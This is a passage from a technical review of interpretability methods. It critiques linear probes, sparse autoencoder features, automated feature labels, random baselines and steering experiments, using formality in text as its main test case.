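An average formality score near zero can mean that raters found a sentence neutral or that they disagreed about it. All five raters gave a sentence recommending peppermint tea a score between −1 and 1, so it is neutral. Another sentence addresses a governor respectfully and then wishes someone in hell, and its scores ran from −3 to 3. Longer texts have more room to mix formal and informal language, and on whole forum posts the correlation between raters varied from 0.34 to 0.64. The human labels are therefore less dependable on longer texts, where formality is most clearly a global concept.

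Pavlick and Tetreault also wanted to separate style from topic, so they asked crowdworkers to rewrite 1,000 informal sentences more formally. In a sample of 100 rewrites, half changed the capitalisation, 39% changed the punctuation and a third paraphrased part of the sentence. A statistical model trained on the ratings picked the more formal sentence in a pair 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard readability formula.

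The GYAFC corpus has the same design on a larger scale. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* used a classifier to estimate formality, and the average was −1.06 for the informal sentences and only 0.12 for their formal rewrites. The "formal" half of the corpus is therefore mostly neutral English. Since 46% of a sample of rewrites changed the capitalisation, a probe that separates the two halves may detect little more than capital letters. Formality labels also transfer badly. The predictions of a classifier trained on ratings of Yahoo Answers in general had a correlation of only 0.38 with new ratings from two topic areas of the same site. Retraining on ratings from those areas raised it to 0.56.

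### Formality as a sum of word counts

Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, proposed a formula that needs no raters. It contrasts words whose meaning depends little on context, such as nouns, with words like "we" and "there", which the reader can interpret only by knowing who is writing and where. With each frequency as a percentage of all the words in the text, the formula is

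$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles} - \text{pronouns} - \text{verbs} - \text{adverbs} - \text{interjections} + 100\big).$$

The result, called the F-score, runs from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to F1. In the following counts for the two library notices, contractions are split in two, "any" and "some" count as adjectives, "owing to" counts as two prepositions, and "heads up" counts as two interjections.

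| | Formal notice | Casual notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 5 | 4 |
| Adjectives | 2 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 5 | 2 |
| Articles | 1 | 0 |
| Pronouns | 1 | 1 |
| Verbs | 3 | 5 |
| Interjections | 0 | 3 |
| All words | 17 | 16 |
| F-score | 76.5 | 43.8 |

In the formal notice, 13 words count towards formality and 4 count against it. The difference is 9 words, or 52.9% of the 17. Adding 100 to 52.9 and halving the result gives 76.5.

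The formula also ranks whole genres sensibly. In Heylighen and Dewaele's Dutch data, newspapers scored 68.1, novels 52.5 and different kinds of speech between 38.7 and 44.1. It is much weaker on single sentences, where Pavlick and Tetreault found correlations with human ratings of only 0.16 to 0.35. For example, the casual "Free pizza at Dave's place on Friday!!!" scores 100 because it contains only nouns, prepositions and an adjective, while the more formal "We regret that we cannot assist you" scores about 7.

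Richer counts predict human formality ratings better. A model that used only the words and short phrases in a sentence had a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings for Yahoo Answers and 0.43 for news. Adding grammatical structure, word vectors and other information raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.48. Local cues therefore capture much of what people respond to when they rate a sentence's formality.

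This creates a problem for probes. Give each word a score $s_t$ of 1 if the formula adds it, −1 if the formula subtracts it and 0 otherwise. For a text of $T$ words, the F-score is then

$$F = 50\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big).$$

Suppose a network encodes each word's part of speech but nothing about the text as a whole, and that some direction $w$ in its representations gives $w \cdot x_t = s_t$. A researcher can still recover the F-score exactly by averaging the representations over the text and training a linear probe on the average, because the average of $w \cdot x_t$ is the average of $s_t$. The score for the whole text then comes from the researcher's averaging. The same holds for capital letters, contractions and slang, so a correct classification does not prove that the network represents formality as such.

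Probing a single token, usually the last, is a partial remedy, because the network itself must have moved the information there. But that information may be only a count of cues. It is more informative to compare the probe with a classifier that receives only those counts. If the probe does no better, it provides no evidence that the network represents anything beyond them.

### Probes and their controls

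To find where a network encodes formality, a researcher trains a separate probe for each layer. If the texts come in pairs, like the two library notices, both members of a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe is tested on content it was trained on.

Hewitt and Liang's control, which gives every word type a random label, doesn't carry over directly to whole texts. It works because words recur, so a probe can memorise the label for "library" in training and apply it when the word appears in the test set. Whole texts rarely recur, so if each had its own random label, any probe would score about 50% on new texts, however easily it memorised labels. A better control would assign random labels to something that does recur, such as authors or topics. If the probe learned those labels easily, it could also have learned to predict formality from the author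 or topic.

Researchers disagree about whether the probe should be linear. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) cites arguments that linear probes memorise less, and others that some linguistic properties may not be linearly separable. It uses a small network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The extra flexibility would matter if a network stored formality along a curve.

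Another common check is to shuffle the labels many times and see how often a probe does as well by chance, but this doesn't detect confounds. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probes for types of reasoning reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 41, and a test with 5,000 shuffles put the probability of such a result by chance below 0.0002. Yet the format of the questions entirely explained the result. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection with both format and reasoning, so the test can't show which one the probe detected.

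A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained on Othello game records. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Something similar could happen with formality, because people's standard for "informal" depends on the genre. Raters gave the news sentence "He bought and bought and never stopped" a score of −2.2, although it is far more formal than the least formal sentences on Yahoo Answers. If a network encodes how formal a text is for its genre, a probe trained on one scale for all genres could miss it.

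### Two older label tests

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. They collected images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images that don't, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then calculated whether moving an image's activations slightly along this vector would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra", and reported the share of zebra images for which it would. As a baseline, they used vectors trained on random sets of images. The linear classifier is an ordinary probe, but measuring the effect on the class score also partly tests whether the network uses the concept.

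Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started with individual neurons in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts and materials. Texture and scene labels applied to whole images, and a program assigned the colour labels. They set each neuron's threshold so that the neuron fired on 0.5% of all image positions. They measured the overlap between those positions and each concept's labelled area, dividing the area that both covered by the area that either covered. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04.

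This procedure is biased against common global concepts. Suppose a concept applies to whole images and covers a share $p$ of all positions. A neuron counts as firing at only 0.5% of positions, so even if all of them fall within the concept, the overlap is only $0.005/p$, which is below 0.04 whenever $p$ exceeds 12.5%. For a property of half of all images, as formality might be of texts, the overlap could reach only 0.01, so no neuron would count as detecting it. The problem is smaller for rare types of scene. A test that compares a feature's activations with labels has to count the feature as active about as often as the concept occurs.

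### Register and style in language models

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) has one of the cleaner results on register, although it concerns Japanese. Japanese grammar requires speakers to choose among respectful, humble and polite forms. Braun wrote 56 pairs of scenarios that share content and register-neutral wording but call for different forms, for example because the speaker is addressing a client's senior manager. At layer 15 of 28 in TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.96.

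The probe can't have counted honorifics, because the prompts were worded in a neutral register. It may have picked up words that identify the listener, such as job titles, which have to differ between scenarios. The sample is also small, with only about 34 prompts in each test set, though Braun averaged over five random splits.

Braun also tested whether the model's preferred continuation changed when the scenario did. For honorifics, it changed on 93% of items. For omitted subjects and for references to in-groups and out-groups, probes scored 0.48 and 0.38, no better than chance, yet the preferred continuation changed on 77% and 79% of items. Braun concludes that the model computes these distinctions while generating and does not store them at the end of the prompt. For indirect refusals, the probe scored 0.95, but the preferred continuation changed on only 43% of items. Braun attributes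 this to a flaw in the items, in which politeness was correlated with the length of the continuation. A probe score at one token, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses a concept.

Kialy and colleagues compared slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "fire". They measured SAE features only at the ambiguous word, so their test concerns the register of one word in context, not of a whole text. For each of English, Hebrew and Russian, they listed the 100 features whose firing rate rose most in slang. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on exactly two and 210 were on only one. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average number on all three lists was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. The directions of the ten shared features had an average cosine similarity of 0.152, about eight times their typical similarity to random features.

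But keeping the word the same changes its meaning. In "that movie was straight fire", "fire" is praise, and so are several of the other slang examples, including the Hebrew word for "fire" and the Russian word for "gun". A feature for enthusiastic praise would also activate more on slang in all three languages. Praise doesn't fully explain these features, though, because the formality of the model's output shifted when Kialy and colleagues steered with them. GYAFC has the opposite weakness, because its rewrites keep the meaning and change the words. No dataset can keep both the same, since word choice is part of register. But to succeed on the slang sentences, a probe trained on GYAFC pairs would have to rely on something the two datasets share.

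Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, looked for formality in the individual neurons of LLaMA-3. They ran formal and informal GYAFC sentences through the model separately, took the neurons with the highest activations for each style, and discarded those on both lists. When they applied an earlier selection method to political texts, nearly 95% of the neurons it selected for Democratic and Republican style overlapped. Most of the neurons specific to formal or informal text were in the last few layers.

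Switching off those neurons had only a modest effect on output. When the model rewrote informal sentences formally, a classifier judged 80.0% of the results to be formal. That share was 80.5% with the informal neurons switched off and 76.3% with the formal ones switched off. Either the information is spread well beyond these neurons, or many of them respond to something else that differs between the two sets of sentences.

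The studies disagree about where in the network register appears. Braun's probe did best in the middle layers, and the survey on linear representations reports the same for political perspective and for a set of traits including sycophancy and truthfulness. Kialy and colleagues found a tighter cluster at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT than at layer 9, and almost no usable activity at layer 31. Lai and colleagues found register at the very end of the network, which their method may partly explain, because ranking neurons by raw activation favours any layer where activations are generally large. It is also plausible that the middle layers estimate the register and the last ones turn that estimate into particular words, so both findings could be right.

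SAE studies of "style" don't always test formality. In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) mention formality as an example of what one might control, but their experiments concern feedback on programming exercises at six levels of cognitive complexity, from remembering to creating. They assigned each piece of feedback to the level whose average SAE code was nearest. The best accuracy was 43% at layer 15 and about 30% at layers 5 and 28, compared with 17% for guessing. At layer 15, with the most examples, accuracy fell to about 37% under stronger sparsity penalties, which fits the argument that sparsity removes weak, widespread properties.

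### SAE features against ordinary probes

A sparse probe tests whether a few SAE features are enough to recover a label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the method works like this:

1. Run the texts through the model and pass the last token's representation through the SAE.
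2. For each feature, find the difference between its average activations on the two classes.
3. Keep the $k$ features with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128.
4. Train a linear classifier on those features alone and test it on new texts.

They scored probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A good score with $k = 1$ is evidence that the SAE isolates the concept, but a good score with $k = 128$ shows little more than that the network encodes the concept.

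Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse probes to five standard kinds would help if, for each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data. They chose sparse probes on 14 of 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average accuracy on the test data. Sparse probes also didn't help when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. The tasks include toxicity, spam, clickbait, emotion in tweets and whether a machine wrote the text. None is about formality or register, so the result applies to formality only by analogy.

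Two of the individual features they examined suggest how a search for formality could go wrong. One distinguished text written by GPT-3.5 from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, machine text more often ended in a full stop and human text in a space. The other feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. In both cases, the score on the original data would have justified a label that was wrong or too broad.

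Sometimes the labels were wrong. In a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but had an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were sentences that people had wrongly marked as grammatical. Three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes overturned 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which in turn was more accurate than an ordinary probe. All three classifiers had learned from the original labels, but a classifier with fewer parameters has less capacity to learn the mistakes in them. Formality ratings also contain a lot of noise, so if a candidate feature scores low, someone should read the examples where the feature and the ratings disagree.

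For global concepts, it matters how a probe combines tokens. Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for sparse probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets. Sparse probes that used only the last token beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets, and pooling over tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also pooled tokens, using learned weights, the figure dropped to 8.7%, so the advantage had come largely from using the whole text.

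Not everyone concludes from these results that SAEs have failed. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point, and they cite work in which classifiers that used every SAE feature beat ordinary probes on safety-related tasks, though the ordinary probes saw only one token. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, for which nobody has labels to train a probe. This is a fair reply to the complaint that probes classify better, but the worry about formality remains, because a researcher who had never thought of formality could discover it only if the SAE gave it a recognisable feature.

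Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, suggest instead judging an SAE's features by how closely they match the performance of features built from labels. The feature for a label is the average representation of inputs with that label, minus the average over all inputs. For formality, this would be the average for formal texts minus the average for all texts. Braun found that directions computed from averages in this way came within one or two percentage points of a trained probe wherever a linear signal existed.

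Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs against human labels in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives the other something. The labels were the two names and their order. SAEs trained on these sentences had interpretable features for the labels, and some did about as well as the supervised features at editing what the model would write next. The SAEs also tended to favour features with large activations and to split one intuitive concept into many features. These labels are local, and they came from earlier work that had established how the model solves the task. Makelov and colleagues also tried other sets of labels, which worked no better. For formality, no comparable analysis has shown whether "formal" is the variable that a model computes with.

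### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Some concepts have no SAE feature because they are rare. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model from Anthropic. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers compared how often concepts from several categories occurred in the training data with whether an SAE had a feature for them. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in active use. By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion active features to have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

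Formality is common. If half of a model's training text is formal, even a dictionary of a few hundred features should have room for formality, so its absence from a dictionary of millions must have a cause other than lack of room. Extra width mostly makes room for rarer and more specific concepts, such as the style of diplomatic notes or wedding invitations, and may do little for formality in general. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, sparse probes were about equally accurate whether the SAE had 16,000 features or a million, but they were more accurate when more features could be active at once.

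## Counterexamples, interventions and random baselines

A feature can separate formal texts from informal ones without tracking formality. Suppose 70% of the formal emails in a collection end with "sincerely" and none of the informal ones contain the word. A feature that fires only on that word has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, for an F1 of 0.82, and a researcher could name it "formality". To find out what it tracks, we need to test it on formal texts without "sincerely" and informal texts with it.

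### Inserting cues and writing counterexamples

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem implies that sparse codes keep stock phrases and lose the rest of a behaviour, ran such a test for reasoning in 22 configurations. Each configuration combined a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a rule for ranking features.

In each configuration they compared passages of step-by-step reasoning with passages of ordinary web text, all 64 tokens long. They took each feature's highest activation in every passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the largest differences became the candidate "reasoning" features. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so these features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

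Next, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, for example by putting three at the start of a passage. A feature that tracks reasoning should barely respond to a stray "wait" or "therefore". They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if the most effective one raised its activation by 0.2 standard deviations. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates met this criterion in the main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did in the eight other configurations.

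The criterion is rather lenient, since 0.2 is a small effect. Only 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations showed a large effect (0.8 or more). In one configuration, inserting the tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The inserted tokens therefore explain much of the response in that configuration, but probably not all of it.

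Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 364 did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration, 248 in total, with counterexamples written by Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini saw the tokens and passages that activated a feature most strongly and proposed what the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- **Possible false positives** were passages without reasoning that fitted the proposed pattern. One counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
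- **Possible false negatives** were paraphrases of the activating passages that were supposed to keep the reasoning and change the wording. One counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each had succeeded. It then judged whether the feature tracked reasoning. It concluded that none of the 248 features did, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations.

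One rejected feature, from Gemma-3-4B, fired on first-person planning such as "First, I should consider" and on a passage about thoroughly stocking an office break room with coffee. When Gemini removed the first-person phrasing from a subtraction problem about stickers but kept the subtraction, the feature stopped firing.

Other counterexamples are more debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning passage, the writer works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, and many people would call that reasoning. Some of the paraphrases state a conclusion without the steps. Gemini also had up to fifty attempts at each kind of counterexample, which makes this a very strict test. The result of zero would be more informative if we knew how often a good probe, or a feature that everyone agrees is correctly labelled, would pass.

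A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues ranked features separately on mathematics problems and on general questions. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the two lists of 100 features shared only 11 to 32. We would expect a general reasoning feature to appear on both lists, but the shared features they examined further also tracked things like mathematical notation and formal phrasing.

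They limit their conclusion to single features selected by this kind of contrast. The network may spread reasoning over many features or encode it nonlinearly, and some features may respond both to a cue and to reasoning itself. The experiment is therefore evidence that these SAEs don't isolate reasoning in one feature, but it doesn't settle whether the models encode reasoning.

### The same test for a formality feature

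Suppose an SAE feature fires on most formal notices and few casual ones, and its strongest tokens are "apologise" and "inconvenience". A false positive would be a casual text that contains these words and activates the feature:

> lol the library's put up ANOTHER "we apologise for any inconvenience" sign, it's been shut all week

A false negative would be a formal text that contains neither word and leaves the feature silent:

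> The reading room will remain closed until the repairs are complete. Readers may collect reserved items from the front desk.

If the feature fails on both texts, it probably tracks the stock phrase. If it gets both right, we can rule out the phrase, but the feature could still be responding to capital letters or full stops. We would then need to test formal texts in lower case, and so on for every other cue we can think of. Counterexamples can therefore refute a label faster than they can support it, because support requires ruling out the alternatives one at a time.

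Token insertion needs more care for formality than for reasoning. Adding "apologise" to a chat message may make it slightly more formal, so a feature that tracks formality should respond a little. A cut-off of 0.2 standard deviations could count this correct response against the feature. It would be fairer to ask people to rate the edited messages and check whether the feature's activation rises more than their ratings do. People should also rate the paraphrases, because rewording a formal text can easily make it less formal.

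### Automated labels and their scores

Researchers can't write counterexamples by hand for tens of thousands of features, so they usually have language models label the features and score the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 texts that activate the feature most strongly, and have a language model write a short description of what they share.
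2. Assemble a test set of 50 texts that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random texts that don't.
3. Give the description to a separate copy of the model, which predicts for each text whether the feature fires.
4. Report the share of correct predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

In one of several variants, called "fuzzing", the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. An older method, simulation, has the model predict the activations and compares the predictions with the real values, but it takes more compute.

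A wrong label can score well under this procedure. Suppose the feature that fires only on "sincerely" is labelled "formal writing". If 48 of the 50 activating texts are formal, the second model classifies those 48 correctly. If 20% of the corpus is formal, about 40 of the 50 random texts are informal, and the model classifies those correctly too, so the label scores about 0.88. If the 50 non-activating texts had all been formal texts without the word "sincerely", the same label would have scored 0.48. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of non-activating texts, and random ones are too easy to rule out.

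Labels can also be too narrow. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the labels in *AxBench* from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. They note that its automated labels often favour single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. An SAE could therefore have a global feature whose label mentions only one of its surface cues.

### Random baselines

If these scores measured what a network has learned, a network with random weights should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

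In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token, such as "library", received a new random vector. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also cite the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

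This is probably because a random network still computes much the same vector each time it receives the same token. An SAE can therefore find features for single tokens, which are easy to label correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. It tended to be lower in the random ones, whose features did not become more complex in later layers.

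They recommend that researchers routinely compare SAEs with random baselines and develop measures of how abstract a feature is. Entropy is only a rough measure, since features in the noise control also had high entropy, though no label predicted their activations. To find a feature for formality, we would look for one with high entropy and a label that predicts its activations well on difficult texts.

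Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels for this version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Training could still shape the features substantially, because a vector of length 1 that satisfies the constraint can have a component of 0.6 in a direction that training chooses, and the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, was free to learn. When they froze the encoder at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder, about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

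Their probing results are more relevant to a search for formality, since most of the concepts, such as sentiment, language and news topic, are properties of whole texts. They classified texts using only the best feature for each concept. At one sparsity level, accuracy was 70% for an ordinary SAE, 70% for one with frozen random directions and 65% for one with a frozen random encoder, where guessing would give 50%. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so a few are likely to match any given concept by chance. Anyone who reports the best formality feature in a large SAE should therefore also report the best one in a random SAE, as Klotz and colleagues did for bird attributes.

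Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the real features either. On artificial data with 3,200 known features that varied in frequency, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of current tests, and they would count an SAE that clearly beat the random versions as stronger evidence of real features. When a random baseline also scores high, it shows that a high score need not come from what the network or the SAE has learned, but not that a particular trained feature is meaningless.

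### Steering as a test of use

The tests so far concern when a feature fires, while steering tests whether its direction can change what the model writes. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, compares steering with other ways of controlling a model. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steered each model as it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent reply that ignores the concept scores 0.

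They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
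| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Instructing the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with an SAE feature. The probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst directions for steering. Using labelled texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor one for producing it.

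A method based on word counts, with no access to the network, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in the test texts, which a language model had written. High detection scores on such texts are therefore weak evidence that a method has found more than surface cues.

An SAE feature could score badly at steering because its direction has little effect, or because its label is wrong and the judge looks for the wrong concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) investigated the second explanation by relabelling features with the tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature received the tag "baseball" if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted well whether the post had that tag. They left out rare tags and features that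 seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches on each site.

With these labels, steering on several sites scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, did in AxBench, though prompting still did better overall. When Jørgensen and Hansen considered only the rating for including the concept, the gap between steering and prompting nearly disappeared. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so the improvement didn't come mainly from choosing features already known to steer well.

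The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tested the best matches while AxBench sampled from a list of existing labels. It still shows that poor labels explain a good part of the low AxBench scores. The topic of a post is also a global concept, so SAEs can have usable features for at least some global concepts. But topic may be an easy case, because a post about baseball contains many words related to baseball, while formality often depends on small choices between synonyms.

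### Why successful steering doesn't confirm a label

Successful steering shows that a feature's direction can cause an effect, but it doesn't by itself confirm the feature's true label, because a feature for a single surface cue can also change the style of a whole text. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that it would confirm the label, since steering is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on the quirks of one dataset.

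Suppose a feature represents only the word "apologise", and we add its direction while the model writes. As in the two-register example, a single formal word makes further formal wording more likely. If adding the direction has the same effect as the word, the model will also become more likely to write "children" instead of "kids". A judge would then correctly rate its output as more formal, even though the feature represents only one word.

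Ma and colleagues make the same argument about "wait", arguing that a model pushed to write the word may then reconsider its answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found that steering with a reasoning-related SAE feature made Gemma models solve mathematics problems step by step, and that the effect resembled that of adding a guiding word to the prompt.

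Failed steering is also hard to interpret. When Ma and colleagues amplified three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on competition mathematics problems stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the other two. The lack of improvement suggests that the features don't control useful reasoning, but adding a large vector to the activations can damage a model whatever the vector represents.

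Sometimes a feature's effect has no obvious connection with its label. Xie steered Gemma-2-9B-it with two features whose automated labels concerned audio and punctuation, and the model wrote entirely in lower case on 91% and 92% of the test prompts. It never did so without steering or an instruction. Steering with a feature whose label concerned JSON, a data format, produced no valid JSON. Lower-case text looks informal, so someone who measured only the formality of the output might have concluded that the first two features encode register.

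Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a label can correctly describe when a feature fires without describing what its direction does. Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it that fires when the model points out that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 97% of its answers to questions about its interests. Subtracting a moderate amount of the feature's direction lowered the share to 61%. An experimenter who stopped there would probably have considered the label confirmed.

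But the model also wrote as "we" in all of the steered answers, compared with 6% of the unsteered ones, and the steered text was about as fluent and varied as before. The label "AI disclaimer" describes the texts in which the feature normally fires, but steering along its direction also changes the voice of the whole answer. Similarly, subtracting a feature labelled "formality" might produce a cheerful sales pitch instead of casual English.

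Nobody knows how common such cases are. Steering a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B replaced disclaimers with philosophical musing, but only 12 of 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features most associated with introspective answers in that model and found no further cases, possibly because Qwen's text became repetitive before a change of voice could appear. Standard repetition checks missed much of this damage, flagging no problems in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as usual.

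Steering experiments therefore need to test several strengths in both directions, measure text quality and include a comparison with random directions of the same size. Random directions can also degrade the text, and in Qwen large ones reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third. Kialy and colleagues' comparison with random features shows that not just any change of that size would have made the output less formal, but their slang features could still represent something else that leads to informal text.

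To find out whether the model uses a supposed formality feature when nobody is steering it, we would have to remove the feature while the model continues a formal text that contains none of the known cues, and see whether the continuation becomes less formal. But removing one feature may not be enough. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together replaced the content with meaningless placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

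Researchers who remove a group of features must also account for the size of the change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing one feature in Llama-3.1-8B did about as much damage as suppressing three when they made the two changes equal in size.

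## Retraining experiments: changing what the autoencoder sees or predicts

When a search for a formality feature fails, either the language model or the SAE could be responsible. Retraining experiments try to find out which by keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE. If the new SAE has a formality feature that the old one lacked, the model's representations must already have contained the information. If the new SAE also lacks one, we learn less, because it may have missed formality too.

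The inference is strongest when both SAEs receive the same input. An SAE that computes its features from one token's representation can only find what the model stored at that token, but one that receives an average over a whole text may find a pattern that exists only in the tokens taken together. Matryoshka and Temporal SAEs use one token at a time. Temporal Feature Analysis also uses earlier tokens, and turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs use averages.

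### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested SAEs that share their features, like Russian dolls. The smallest must reconstruct the representation from the first few features alone, the next from a larger set, and so on. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train all of them at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

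where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. A small extra term revives features that have stopped firing.

The design targets feature absorption. In the earlier dalmatian example, full absorption reduced the sparsity penalty by $0.05\lambda$ without worsening the reconstruction. If we add a nested SAE whose only feature is "animal", its average error rises by 0.05 when that feature doesn't fire on dalmatians. Full absorption therefore no longer lowers the total loss at any $\lambda$ below 1. Partial absorption can still lower it slightly. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when a tenth of the feature is absorbed.

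On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE's general features stopped firing whenever a more specific one fired, while the general features in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and slightly worse reconstruction.

General categories are not the same as global concepts, though. One of the main examples is a feature for female words in children's stories, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a wider ordinary SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. "Female word" is more general than "Lily", but whether it applies can still be determined from a single token.

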